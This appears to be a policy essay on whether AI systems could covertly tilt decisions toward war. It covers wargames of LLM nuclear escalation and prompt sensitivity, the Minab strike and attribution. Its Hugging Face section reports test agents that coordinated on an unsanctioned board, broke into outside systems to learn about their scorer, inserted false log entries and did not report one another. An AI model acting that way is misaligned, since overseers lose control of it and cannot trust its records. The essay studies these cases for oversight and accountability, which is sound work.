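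In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) of King's College London tested newer models in longer simulated crises. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear powers loosely modelled on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced an intention and chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time. The thirty available actions ranged from complete surrender to strategic nuclear war. The 21 games lasted 329 turns in total and produced about 780,000 words of reasoning.

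At least one side used tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games. Threats rarely worked, and opponents de-escalated after only 25 per cent of nuclear-level actions. Eight of the thirty options were concessions, and no model ever chose one, even when losing. The mildest action any model took was returning to the starting position, which made up about 7 per cent of choices.

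Deadlines seemed to matter a great deal. GPT-5.2 lost all four of its games against other models when the crisis had no time limit, mostly because it held back while its opponents advanced. It won six of its eight games with a deadline. On a scale that ends at 1,000 with strategic nuclear war, its typical peak rose from 175 to 900. Officials who had tested such a model only without deadlines would have thought it cautious. Payne acknowledges that only certain scenarios had deadlines, so other features of those scenarios may explain part of the change.

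In Payne's simulation, strategic nuclear war broke out three times, but a model chose it only once. In the other two cases, GPT-5.2 chose a lesser action, which a rule simulating accidents turned into all-out war. Such accidents raised an action by up to three steps, and only the side that suffered one was told it was unintended. They resemble covert contributions in that the opponent sees the act but has to guess the intent. The models sometimes exploited this uncertainty. One reasoned that its own accident had probably convinced its rival that it was reckless, and that this would help it keep the territory it had gained.

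The rules of the game help to explain these results. On each turn the side that had escalated further gained territory, and a large enough lead ended the game, so restraint tended to lose. A real government might consider it a success to give up a border district and avoid a nuclear war, but in this simulation that would have counted as a defeat. The models also received profiles of their leaders, one of which described a gambler with a high tolerance for risk.

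The latest of these experiments found a much lower rate of nuclear use. Jensen and colleagues at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, and the company Scale AI asked eight models about 151 nuclear-policy scenarios. They varied the real country being advised and asked every question five times, which produced about 380,000 answers. In the 76 scenarios about escalation, a model could recommend no escalation, threatening or using conventional force, or threatening or using nuclear weapons. Every model recommended using nuclear weapons less than 2 per cent of the time, but recommended nuclear threats 8 to 22 per cent of the time, depending on the model.

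GPT-5.2 took part in both experiments. It hardly ever recommended nuclear use when asked a single question, but it used at least tactical nuclear weapons in 64 per cent of its games. These results measure different things, since a game contains many decisions, but they still show how much the setting matters. A model that gives prudent answers to separate questions may behave differently after twenty turns of losing ground, and an official in a long crisis would be using it in conditions closer to those of the game.

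### How little it takes to change the advice

A model's fixed tendencies matter less for a covert contribution than how easily somebody could shift its advice. Jensen and colleagues tested this by adding a couple of sentences to the same scenario, one saying that the situation endangered the country's survival and another raising a strategic nuclear strike as a possible response. The additions increased the share of answers that recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use by 8.3 percentage points for the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3.2, by 4.2 for GPT-5.2 and by 4.1 for GLM-4.7, another Chinese model. They made no significant difference to the other five models' answers.

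An eight-point rise from two sentences fits the definition of a small push quite well. Someone with access to the template for a ministry's daily briefing could add such sentences, and each would look like ordinary caution. But the original two were not very subtle, and they did not affect most of the models.

The country receiving the advice made a bigger difference. Averaged over all eight models, 31 per cent of recommendations were nuclear when the model advised North Korea and 10 per cent when it advised the United States. Jensen and colleagues do not call this a bias, because the advice may reflect governments' different doctrines. In one sample, a quarter of the answers for China mentioned its promise never to use nuclear weapons first.

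Chance can influence a model's answer as much as wording does. When the researchers asked the same question five times, changing only the order of the options, all five answers agreed for only 43 per cent of the escalation prompts. For 24 per cent of these prompts, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. An official who asks once will see only one of those answers. If that answer pushed the official towards war, no one would have intended it, and the model would not need to have any fault that an ordinary test would reveal.

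Elbaum and Panter showed that users can also make a model calmer. They repeated the game of Rivera and colleagues with one small model, Mistral-7B, which had little safety training. Its average escalation score was 6.37. They then tried several simple changes:

| Change | Average escalation score | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.37 | – |
| Lower the setting that controls randomness from 1 to 0.5 | 3.96 | 38% |
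| Lower it to 0.01 | 3.33 | 48% |
| Add a short summary of research on escalation | not given | 8% |
| Tell the model to weigh its aims against the risk of unwanted reactions | 4.61 | 28% |
| Tell the model to think about ways to de-escalate | 2.76 | 57% |

The original instructions were about 1,800 words long, and each addition was under fifty words. With the last change, there were no nuclear actions. Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature, because officials can control escalation without technical training.

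This result is reassuring only if the person who writes the instructions wants restraint. If fifty words can halve a model's escalation score, a different fifty might raise it, although Elbaum and Panter did not test that. They also measured only escalation, so we don't know whether the agents that escalated less were any worse at protecting their countries' interests. A ministry that found the fifty words made its model too cautious might remove them for good reasons.

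Someone could also influence the advice by altering the facts the model receives, without changing the model or its instructions. Chupilkin (2025), in *The Prompt War*, measured which facts matter most. He wrote five scenarios that resembled recent or possible wars, such as an invasion to remove suspected weapons of mass destruction and a campaign to seize a self-governing island. In each scenario he set seven conditions to either a high or a low value, which gave 640 versions in total. He gave each version to GPT-4o-mini 100 times, and each time the model rated its willingness to invade from 0 to 100.

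The average rating was about 35, and roughly a fifth of the answers were above 50. Strong domestic support added 26 points and a high chance of victory added 23. Heavy military casualties, economic damage and international condemnation each subtracted less than half as much, and civilian deaths in the invaded country had the smallest effect. The same two conditions mostly had the largest effects on the other models Chupilkin tried, but those models differed enormously in their general willingness to fight. GPT-4o averaged 2 points and Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged 39.

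If an intelligence service or a biased program inflated a country's estimated chance of victory, a model that used the estimate could recommend war for reasons that seemed sound, and an inspection of the model would find nothing unusual. However, the experiment changed the estimate from at most 30 per cent to at least 70 per cent, which is a larger change than most forgers could make unnoticed. It does not show what a change from 50 to 55 per cent would do.

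### From a simulation to a cabinet

None of these experiments included government officials, who would discuss the advice with colleagues and answer to voters for their decisions. Jensen and colleagues also had no human answers for comparison, so their figures cannot show whether the models are more aggressive than the officials they would be advising. An earlier study by Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. According to Payne, the models were significantly more aggressive.

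Fixed lists of options make these experiments more artificial. When Jensen and colleagues let models reject all the listed options in a sample of questions, the models did so in 19 per cent of answers about escalation and 39 per cent of the others. They usually proposed combining options or attaching conditions, as a diplomat might. Language can also matter. In one experiment that Jensen and colleagues cite, some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English. Developers have since replaced most of the models in these experiments with newer ones, which may behave better or worse.

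How much a machine's advice affects a decision depends on how much people rely on it. The clearest evidence about this reliance comes from psychology. Horowitz describes an experiment by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick in which people performed a monitoring task, some with an automated aid that was very reliable but not perfect. Those without the aid did better. People with it missed events that it failed to point out, and they followed its recommendations even when these contradicted their training and other indicators that were entirely accurate. Psychologists call this automation bias, and it also occurs in war. In 2003, false confidence in the American Patriot missile system's ability to identify aircraft contributed to attacks on friendly planes.

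People can also trust a machine too little. Surveys about a decade ago found that American soldiers on the ground preferred air support from crewed aircraft over drones with identical capabilities. Horowitz combines the two tendencies in a theory of how militaries adopt technology. At first they expect too much of it and overlook its errors. Then, often after an accident, they trust it less than it deserves. With experience, their expectations come to match what it can do.

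If that theory is right, an AI system is most likely to sway a decision soon after a government adopts it, particularly if the officials using it know little about AI. An experiment by Horowitz and his colleague Lauren Kahn found that people with a little knowledge of AI were the most prone to overconfidence. Underconfidence is also dangerous, because officials who distrust a good warning system may ignore it when it correctly identifies an alarm as false. Horowitz stresses that AI has barely entered nuclear systems and that no evidence yet exists that could settle whether AI makes war more likely.

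### Would the usual checks stop it?

Many people doubt that a hidden fault in an AI system could cause a catastrophe, because so much can stop a government from acting on an error. An attack needs the consent or cooperation of many officials. Rival agencies check one another's claims, often with their own satellites, spies and intercepts. Foreign governments can deny a false report, as Israel did after the AWD News story in 2016. A slanted summary could lead to a missile strike only if none of these checks stopped it.

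*Six Ways AI Could Cause the Next Big War*, a paper from the American policy research institute RAND, reaches a similar conclusion. AI could shift the balance of power, prompt preventive attacks on a rival that is about to gain an advantage, or make aggression easier. Governments might also start wars to distract people from economic upheaval, AI systems might take military action by accident, and decision-support systems might give leaders wrong or very hawkish advice. According to the paper, all six are unlikely to trigger a major war directly, because leaders usually try to manage crises, nuclear weapons discourage aggression, and human oversight and crisis procedures limit the damage a mistake can do.

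AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that the frightening scenarios require a leader to ask an AI for advice about a nuclear strike or to have already handed the decision to a machine, and that both are very unlikely. However, it predicts that AI will make a nuclear war started by humans more likely, through arms racing, miscalculation and the speed of machines.

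Horowitz suggests that militaries might be careful because they test their systems and want them to work, and because leaders dislike giving up control over escalation. But he does not expect every government to be equally cautious. A state that is sure it could retaliate after a nuclear attack has little reason to risk using unreliable software. One that fears losing its weapons in a first strike, as North Korea or perhaps Pakistan might, has more reason to automate. Authoritarian rulers who distrust their own soldiers might also prefer machines that cannot disobey.

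The strength of the friction argument depends on whether the checks are independent. Suppose each official who reviews a slanted summary has a one-in-five chance of missing the slant. If three officials work from separate sources, the chance that all of them miss it is one in 125. If all three work from the same summary, they may miss the slant for the same reason, and the chance could stay close to one in five. In May 1967 Egypt received the false report about Israeli troops through at least three channels, but all three led back to the Soviet government. AI could make this worse if rival agencies bought the same model, because their assessments might then share its errors.

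Checks for false statements may also miss misleading emphasis, such as a summary that places a genuine but doubtful report first and leaves out the analyst's reservation. Israel could deny the AWD News story because the threat in it was invented, but such a summary contains no false statement to deny.

### Starting a war and tilting a decision

Friction could protect governments well against a war that starts from nothing, but much less well against a small push in a crisis where the decision is already close. For example, suppose each of the eleven ministers in Norland's cabinet reads a slanted summary that has a one-in-ten chance of winning over any minister who would otherwise have voted against war. Suppose also that each minister decides independently.

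| Ministers already in favour of war | Further votes needed for a majority | Chance that the summary supplies them |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 0.03% |
| 3 | 3 | 4% |
| 4 | 2 | 15% |
| 5 | 1 | 47% |

The same weak push has almost no chance of swaying a united cabinet, because it would have to persuade six people. The chance is nearly even when the cabinet is divided and persuading any one of six people is enough.

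The table exaggerates the contrast if ministers influence one another. In the extreme case, where the summary convinces everybody or nobody, the chance is 10 per cent whatever the starting vote. A united cabinet would then lose most of its protection, because its eleven members would change their minds together. Real cabinets lie between this case and full independence, and a single respected sceptic may protect them more than several ministers who agree with the last speaker.

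The two Soviet false alarms before the Six-Day War fit this pattern. The messages were nearly the same, but only the second, in May 1967, led Egypt to mobilise, and by then the crisis was much closer to war. Two cases are too few to establish the pattern, though, and Egypt may also have responded differently because it had signed a defence pact with Syria in between.

Tense conditions can also make officials more careful. Six weeks after the false alarm in the Gulf of Tonkin, President Johnson did not order a strike after another doubtful report from the same waters. The first alarm may have made him more cautious, or he may no longer have needed a strike.

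Even if a push tips one vote, later decisions can still prevent war. Norland's generals might delay, Sudland might offer talks, or an ally might refuse its support. If each of two later decisions has an even chance of preventing war, only a quarter of the votes that the summary tipped would end in war. Later decisions therefore reduce the effect of a push even in a close crisis, but the effect remains far above the 0.03 per cent in the first row of the table.

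RAND's conclusion is compatible with this. Its researchers doubt that AI will directly trigger a major war, but they list bad advice from decision-support systems among the factors that could increase the risk of miscalculation and escalation. A small contribution does not need to trigger anything when the crisis already exists. Whether AI could tilt a close decision is a separate question, and the usual checks offer less reassurance about that than about a machine starting a war by itself.

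A human forger who wants to tilt a government's decision has to find a closely divided cabinet, and outsiders struggle to tell a six-to-five split from a nine-to-two one. A bias in a widely used model is present in every summary the model writes, so it will reach the closely divided cabinets without anyone having to identify them. If both sides in a dispute use the same model, the bias may reach both. A bias towards caution would spread in the same way and could prevent some wars, but hardly anyone would have reason to investigate a crisis that ended without one.

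## Would an AI contribution leave more evidence than a human one?

Investigators of past secret contributions to war relied on confessions, quarrels between allies and files that someone had kept. An AI system will not confess, but its operator may hold an exact copy of everything it read and wrote. The operator can also store the system so investigators can test it years later. Investigators lose these advantages if the operator destroys the records, hides them or never makes them. Two events in 2026, a missile strike on an Iranian school and a break-in by AI agents, show how much investigators can learn from the records and who controls them.

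### Running a stored model again

Software that prepares a cabinet's briefing can log its instructions, the reports it received and the text it produced. With some models, the log also includes the chain of thought, which is the reasoning the model writes before it answers. A human analyst who put one report above another may not remember why, or may have reasons to misremember.

Investigators can also give a stored model the same inputs again with one thing changed, which they cannot do with a dead minister. Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, use a version of this method to study accidents caused by AI agents, programs in which a language model acts through software tools. They rebuild each accident offline in two versions that differ only in the cause that the original report blamed, and run models repeatedly in both. For a model M, the effect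 of the blamed cause is

τ_M = Pr[harm | do(cause)] − Pr[harm | do(no cause)]

where "do" means that the experimenter adds or removes the cause. This solves the problem of confounding, since it no longer matters whether a forger chose crises that were already dangerous.

In one of the accidents, in July 2025, a coding agent from Replit deleted a customer's live database, although the customer had told it to change nothing without permission. According to the report, this happened because the agent's development work shared a database with the live site. When Wang and colleagues recreated that setup, current models wiped the data in about half of the sessions. When they used a temporary database instead, the data survived in all 15 sessions. Across all 108 replications, five current models made the reported mistake in 18 to 33 per cent of runs when the reported cause was present, and in at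 most 1 per cent when it was absent.

The commission in Norland could do the same. Suppose a decision-support system wrote the summary the cabinet read on the fourth night, and the summary opened with a warning of an imminent attack. The forged attack order was among the system's source reports, and the ministry kept both the model and the inputs. The commission runs the model 200 times on the original inputs and 200 times without the forged order. The summary opens with the warning in 120 of the runs with the forgery and 40 of the runs without it, so the forgery raised the chance of that opening from 20 to 60 per cent.

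The 40-point difference has a margin of error of about 9 points either way. Ten times as many runs would reduce that to about 3. A researcher comparing real crises would need thousands of them to match that precision. The commission could also swap the two countries' names in every report. If the warning then came first in only 80 of 200 runs, the model was more likely to predict an attack by Sudland than by Norland.

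One re-run would not be enough, because the same model can give different answers to the same question. Wang and colleagues calculate that a model that causes no harm in 15 runs could still have a true rate of harm as high as about 20 per cent.

These runs show what the system would have advised, but not what the ministers would have done. The formula for the probability of necessity gives a 67 per cent chance that the summary would not have been alarming without the forgery. To link the forgery to the war, the commission also needs to know how much more likely the cabinet was to choose war after an alarming summary than after a calm one. The table assumes that ministers saw the forgery only through the summary, and that neither the forgery nor an alarming summary ever made war less likely.

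| Chance of war after a calm summary | Chance of war after an alarming summary | Probability that the war depended on the summary being alarming | Probability that the war depended on the forgery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13% | 14% | 7% | 5% |
| 9% | 14% | 36% | 24% |
| 2% | 14% | 86% | 57% |

The middle row matches the earlier example, in which the probability of necessity was 17 per cent. Knowing that the summary was alarming raises it to 24 per cent. But the probability still ranges from 5 to 57 per cent depending on the cabinet, and nobody can rerun the cabinet's decision. Surviving ministers could say what they would have done, though hindsight would bias their answers. The commission could also ask language models to play the ministers, but the results would be evidence about the models rather than the ministers.

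### Missing logs and fewer accomplices

An AI contribution might leave less evidence than a human one because fewer people may need to know about it. Past secrets often came out because people talked, as Apis and Nasser did, and a forger with a language model may not need a translator or an expert on how a foreign general writes. Someone still has to order the forgery and deliver it, and those involved could still confess or leak.

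The forger can also avoid leaving logs. An intelligence service that runs a freely downloadable model on its own computers sends no prompts to any company, and it can wipe the machine afterwards. Even when logs exist, outsiders rarely see them. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) point out that reporting on accidents with AI agents relies largely on public data, which leaves out sensitive information such as an agent's chain of thought. Wang and colleagues cannot see the companies' logs either, so they fill in missing details with neutral assumptions and test current models. Their results show that a cause can produce a harm, but don't establish that it did so on a particular day.

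Companies also retire models. If the ministry has replaced its model by the time a commission asks for it, a re-run on the new one could be badly misleading, because models can differ as widely as those in Chupilkin's experiment on willingness to invade.

Advice also becomes hard to separate from the reader's own judgement. A minister who reads a slanted summary and later argues for war may remember the opinion as his own. A log might record that he opened the summary, but not how it influenced him. Human advisers influence ministers in the same way, although colleagues are more likely to remember an adviser who spoke in the meeting.

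These difficulties affect some kinds of AI contribution more than others. Someone who plans a forgery expects an inquiry and can choose a system that keeps no records. When a biased or misaligned system slants a summary without anyone's knowledge, its operators have no reason to prevent logging beforehand. Investigators should therefore expect better records of unplanned contributions, which no human could confess to, than of planned ones.

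### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, missiles hit an elementary school in the southern town of Minab. Airwars (2026), which documents civilian casualties, counts at least 157 dead, most of them children. The attack raised the question of how much software contributed to what people did. An AI-assisted decision in a crisis would raise the same question, although this attack was an open act of war and not a covert contribution to starting one.

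The American military was using the Maven Smart System, from the software company Palantir. According to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, Maven combined radar signals, imagery and intercepted communications into one picture of the battlefield and proposed ways to attack. The Decoder reports that Maven included Anthropic's language model, Claude, and that it suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day.

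Investigators attributed the strike quickly. Michigan Public (2026) reported that by 12 March a preliminary assessment had found the United States at fault, and the military had opened a formal investigation that would interview everyone involved. On 19 May the head of U.S. Central Command said the investigation was "coming to an end", according to Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026). In early July the Associated Press (2026) reported that there was still no final accounting, although an official said the military had known almost immediately that the site had been hit. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) reported that the Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November.

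Accounts of AI's role changed over those months:

- In March, Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* cited sources who blamed people, and described the initial rush to blame AI as mistaken.
- A Los Angeles Times report, summarised by The Decoder, described a note from 2019 in which an analyst had flagged changes at the site. The military had classified it as a naval facility. Nobody involved in the strike saw the note, because the systems that held the information were not connected.
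- In July, three sources told CNN that officials had ignored repeated warnings to check old intelligence again. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) adds that the military's targeting platform itself displayed such alerts.
- In September, Bloomberg reported that Pentagon investigators had found several contributing causes, including faulty intelligence, outdated images and excessive reliance on Maven.

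A French summary of the Bloomberg report attributed the strike to Palantir's AI in its headline, *Les enquêteurs du Pentagone affirment que l'IA de Palantir est à l'origine*. That is a much stronger claim than that the AI contributed. Headlines can also blame AI wrongly. Wang and colleagues found one in which an AI agent was blamed for deleting a finished season of a Swedish television show, although the broadcaster's own investigation attributed the deletion to human error.

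Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). In June, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played (The Next Web, *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used...*, 2026). EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) reports that the retired general David Petraeus said in October that he also believed a human had made the final decision. The article also cites Bloomberg's report that Maven had recommended the school as a target.

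All of these statements could be true. An officer may have approved the strike because Maven recommended it, and Maven may have recommended it because the database was years out of date. In Mackie's terms, the old classification, the unread note, the ignored alerts and the recommendation could each have been a necessary part of the same sufficient set. The statement that a human made the final decision does not show how far that person relied on the software. According to *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026), witnesses told Congress in September that human approval might not be enough to ensure control over decisions made with AI.

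When software recommends a target and a human approves it, a company can blame the human and officials can blame the software. Neither has to lie, so both could deny responsibility even if every fact were published except how much the recommendation influenced the decision.

Maven's logs, if the military kept them, could show whether the system recommended the school as a target, which data it used, whether an alert appeared and how long the officer took to approve the strike. Investigators could also run the system again with the analyst's note included. If Maven still recommended the school, the missing note would explain less of why the strike happened than it seems to. If Maven no longer recommended it, the failure to connect the databases would look more serious. Neither result would show what the officer would have done, but investigators can question the officer if he or she is alive.

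The long wait for an official account therefore does not show that AI leaves few traces, because the government holds whatever records exist. Foreign Policy In Focus's *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026) objects that no rule requires an independent audit or a public accounting after such a strike. Amodei's answer also suggests that the maker of a model may not know what the model did inside a classified system. Much of what the public has learned about the software's role in the strike came from anonymous officials, so that role would probably have stayed secret for longer if the system had needed fewer officials.

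### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated from one another. *Deviant Machines* (2026) reports that Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing which model was responsible, and that OpenAI linked it to its own agents on 20 July and said so publicly the next day.

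OpenAI then let in three outside investigators, two from the independent evaluator METR and one from the safety organisation Redwood Research. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what they learned in six days on site. They had more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged, and about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' chains of thought.

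They established from these records that about 1,200 agents had used an unsanctioned message board and about 700 of them had joined the attack. They could identify the agent that posted the first message, the agent it handed its notes to, and the hours in which others joined. To check for gaps, they picked 100 messages at random and looked for the transcript in which each was written. They concluded that the agents in their dataset accounted for well over 95 per cent of the relevant activity on the board. Historians of covert operations have no comparable way to measure how much is missing from their archives.

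No agent reported the others, though a search of the transcripts found between three and six that had considered alerting a human. A few agents objected to the attack, and at least one declined to take part, but the investigators could read those objections only afterwards. They would have learned nothing if they had relied on an accomplice coming forward.

The evidence about motive was unusually rich but still left doubts. Hugging Face concluded from its own forensic work that an agent had inferred that the test's answers were stored there and had tried to steal them. The transcripts suggested instead that the agents were mainly looking for information about how the automated scorer worked. They had already found a way to produce the answers, but their reasoning shows that they expected the scorer to disqualify any answer obtained by the wrong method. OpenAI had not set up such a check.

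Wijk and colleagues had an AI system label the reasons written down by 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour. An agent could have several:

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
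| Helping other agents | 21 |

About 60 per cent seemed mainly interested in the scorer, and about 30 per cent in solutions or other agents' records. The investigators warn that they often found these two motives hard to tell apart and had no time to check the labels carefully. *OpenAI-HuggingFace* (2026) notes that agents kept probing Hugging Face even after they had the answer key, which simple theft would not explain.

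The agents wrote these reasons as they acted, so they are better evidence of intent than Apis's confession years later. But a model's written reason may not be what drove its behaviour. Investigators could test this by re-running the agents, telling them at the start that no scorer would check their method, and seeing whether they still attacked Hugging Face. However, about 95 per cent of the agents were copies of one internal research model, and OpenAI had since deactivated it, encrypted it and locked it away, even from its own researchers. A reproduction with other models can show that they behave similarly, but not what the original model would have done.

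The records were also damaged. On 6 July, before the break-in, OpenAI replaced a compromised internal system to fix a security problem, not to hide anything, and this erased an earlier message board. Resets removed short stretches from many transcripts, and the agents had inserted false entries in about 7 per cent of transcripts. The ones investigators found were obvious small tests, and the agents' reasoning suggests that they meant to deceive the automated scorer, not people. Still, Wijk and colleagues could not rule out subtler alterations. An investigator of a future crisis would have the same doubt about any log that the system under suspicion could change.

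OpenAI set the period the investigation covered, agreed to its seven questions, and could redact non-public information. Greenblatt's (2026) summary for Redwood Research lists some of what the investigation did not cover, including message boards that agents had used since May and the later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure. The Decoder reports that METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and let independent researchers investigate the worst ones. According to the Los Angeles Times, California filed a lawsuit in November, which may bring out more information.

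Nobody has worked out how much each of the 700 agents mattered, and perhaps nobody could. *OpenAI-HuggingFace* observes that some of the individual misbehaviour was not egregious and that the damage came from the combination. Most agents could probably have stayed out without changing the result, while the few that made the key discoveries may have mattered a great deal. The investigators did not need to know how much each agent mattered to establish which ones had taken part. The third step of the argument, that a contribution of uncertain causal weight will go untraced, therefore fails here too.

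### Will AI make archives quicker to read?

The Hugging Face transcripts were too long for people to read. Many contained several million tokens, the fragments of words that models process. If the average was two million, the 1,300 transcripts contained about two billion words, which would take one person roughly 65 working years to read at eight hours a day. *The Hermon Moment* (2026) points out that AI systems were therefore both the subject of the inquiry and one of the tools used to conduct it.

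Wijk and colleagues used about $400,000 worth of computing to have AI agents search and summarise the records. They say the investigation would otherwise have been completely infeasible in the time they had. But the AI readers made mistakes that reasonable people would mostly have avoided. One overlooked a large amount of data, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. They also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript they were reading, and one summary did not make clear that an agent's conduct was malicious and deceptive. GPT-5.6 Sol did most of this reading, and about 5 per cent of the agents under investigation were also GPT-5.6 Sol. Greenblatt, quoted in The Code, expects such investigations to become harder.

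Historians could use the same tools for some of the work that exposed earlier deceptions, such as Hanyok's search for the reports that the NSA had left out. An AI system could compare millions of intercepts with the official account of them, or check several governments' records of one conversation against each other for gaps.

However, the delay in earlier cases came mostly from secrecy rather than slow reading, because governments kept Apis's statement and the NSA's evidence secret for decades. AI could help officials review classified papers for release, but only if their government wants to release them. American officials knew within hours or days whose missile had probably hit the school in Minab, but nine months later the public was still waiting for their report.

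AI is more likely to speed up discoveries in papers that are already open but nobody has had time to read. Suppose an archive holds a million documents, ten of which contain evidence of an unknown covert operation. An AI reader that catches nine of the ten, and wrongly flags one innocent document in a thousand, will produce a list of about 1,009 documents, fewer than one in a hundred of them genuine. A historian could check that list in a few months, much less time than it would take to read the whole archive. Anyone who published the list unchecked would accuse governments of about a thousand operations that never happened.

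## Can pushes that may not be traced be deterred?

AI may help historians expose old forgeries sooner, but deterrence depends on what a forger expects before acting. A government considering a secret push in a crisis will weigh the gain against the penalty, and it will discount a penalty that may never come.

### The expected penalty

The simplest measure of such a threat is the size of the penalty multiplied by the chance of suffering it. Suppose that a foreign intelligence service is considering whether to pass a forged attack order to Norland's cabinet. If other countries punished its government, for example with sanctions, that government would lose 100 units. Investigators have a 60 per cent chance of discovering the forgery and, if they do, a 50 per cent chance of naming the right government. The expected penalty is

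100 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 30

If the forgery is worth 20 on the same scale, it does not pay.

If the other countries also insist on proof that the forgery had a real share in causing the war, and such proof succeeds one time in six, the expected penalty falls to 5 and the forgery becomes worthwhile. This happens even though the investigators are just as good at finding forgeries and naming forgers. The other countries would have to raise the penalty above 400 to deter it again.

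Uncertainty about how much an act contributed to a war therefore weakens deterrence only if governments make punishment depend on that contribution. They could instead announce that they will punish anyone who plants a false warning in a crisis, whether or not war follows.

A 30 per cent chance of punishment is not unusually low. *Guardrails Between Agents* (Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin, 2026), a study of crime among simulated AI agents, cites figures from New South Wales, where legal action begins within 90 days for about 30 per cent of non-domestic assaults and 21 per cent of thefts from a person. It also cites research showing that people respond more to how likely they are to be caught than to how harsh the penalty is. Multiplying the chance of punishment by the size of the penalty treats the two as interchangeable, so it may exaggerate how far a heavier penalty can make up for weak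 attribution.

The penalty also has to come in time. The public waited 41 years to learn how the NSA had handled the Tonkin intercepts, and an official who expects to be retired or dead before the files open has little to fear. If half of all exposures came too late to hurt anyone, the expected penalty in the example would fall from 30 to 15, and the forger would expect a net gain even without the stricter rule.

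Only the risk of punishment that an act adds can deter a government from it. A government with a bad reputation might have a 15 per cent chance of being punished for somebody else's forgery. If the penalty is 100, committing the forgery itself raises its expected penalty from 15 to 30, and that increase of 15 is less than a gain of 20.

### A model with several suspects

Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky turn this reasoning into a mathematical model in *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (2020). They had cyberattacks in mind but point out that the same problem arises in conventional wars and insurgencies.

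In the model, several potential attackers face one defender, and at most one of them gets an opportunity to attack. The defender then sees some evidence, which may be misleading, and decides whether to retaliate and against whom. It gains from retaliating against the guilty party but loses from retaliating against an innocent one, so it retaliates only when it is confident enough about who attacked. A potential attacker that gets the opportunity takes it if the gain outweighs the extra risk of retaliation.

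The defender can make three kinds of mistake:

- A false alarm is an attack that never happened. In 2018 the Democratic National Committee told the FBI about an apparent Russian attempt to break into its voter database. The intruders were hackers whom the Michigan Democratic Party had hired to test its defences.
- A detection failure is a real attack that the defender misses. For more than a year, Iranian engineers blamed faulty parts, poor engineering or domestic sabotage for damage that Stuxnet, a malicious program, was doing to their nuclear centrifuges.
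- Misidentification means blaming the wrong attacker. When hackers broke into the Democratic National Committee's servers in 2016, the first suspect was a lone Romanian called Guccifer 2.0. American authorities later concluded that Russian security agencies had invented him.

The main result is that when one actor becomes more aggressive, all the others can attack with less risk of retaliation. Suppose that Norland suffers repeated cyberattacks and has two suspects, Sudland and Eastland. Evidence pointing to Sudland appears after 60 per cent of Sudland's attacks and 20 per cent of Eastland's. If both attack equally often, and false alarms are rare enough to ignore, there is a 75 per cent chance that Sudland is responsible when such evidence appears. Norland requires 70 per cent, so it retaliates. If Eastland starts attacking three times as often, the chance falls to 50 per cent and Norland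 does not retaliate. Sudland can then attack more safely, even though its own behaviour has not changed.

Sudland becomes more suspect again as it attacks more, so attacks do not grow without limit. Baliga and colleagues prove that the model has only one equilibrium because suspicion depends on how often each country attacks relative to the others. The United States concentrated on Russia and China in its 2018 cyber strategy. Baliga and colleagues argue that if Washington ignores lesser attackers, they will attack more, which will make Russia and China less suspect.

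### When better attribution backfires

In the model, whether better attribution improves deterrence depends on which mistakes the defender eliminates, though American defence officials have said that it should.

| Change in the defender's evidence | Effect on deterrence | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| It detects more attacks and always identifies who made the new ones | Stronger | More of the guilty face retaliation, and nobody else gains cover |
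| It misses attacks that it would otherwise have blamed on the wrong country | Stronger | Evidence against the other suspects becomes clearer |
| It has fewer false alarms | Stronger | Each remaining alarm is easier to believe |
| It detects more attacks of every kind and identifies attackers as well as before | Stronger | An alarm is more likely to be real |
| It detects more attacks that are especially hard to attribute | May be weaker | The new cases blur the evidence against everybody |
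| It becomes more certain in cases where it would have retaliated anyway | May be weaker | Ordinary evidence looks poor by comparison |

Baliga and colleagues use an invented example, in which Israel or Saudi Arabia may attack Iran, to show how detecting more attacks can weaken deterrence if the attacks are hard to attribute. Iran retaliates if it is at least 75 per cent sure who attacked. At first it misses a third of Israeli attacks, but evidence against Saudi Arabia is always right. Iran then learns to detect the Israeli attacks it had been missing, but they look like Saudi ones. Evidence against Saudi Arabia is now too unreliable for Iran to act on, so Saudi Arabia attacks more. Some of those attacks look Israeli, which makes evidence against Israel too unreliable as well. In the end both countries attack whenever they can and Iran never retaliates. Similarly, an agency that exposed many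 forgeries without being able to tell who was behind them could deter fewer of them.

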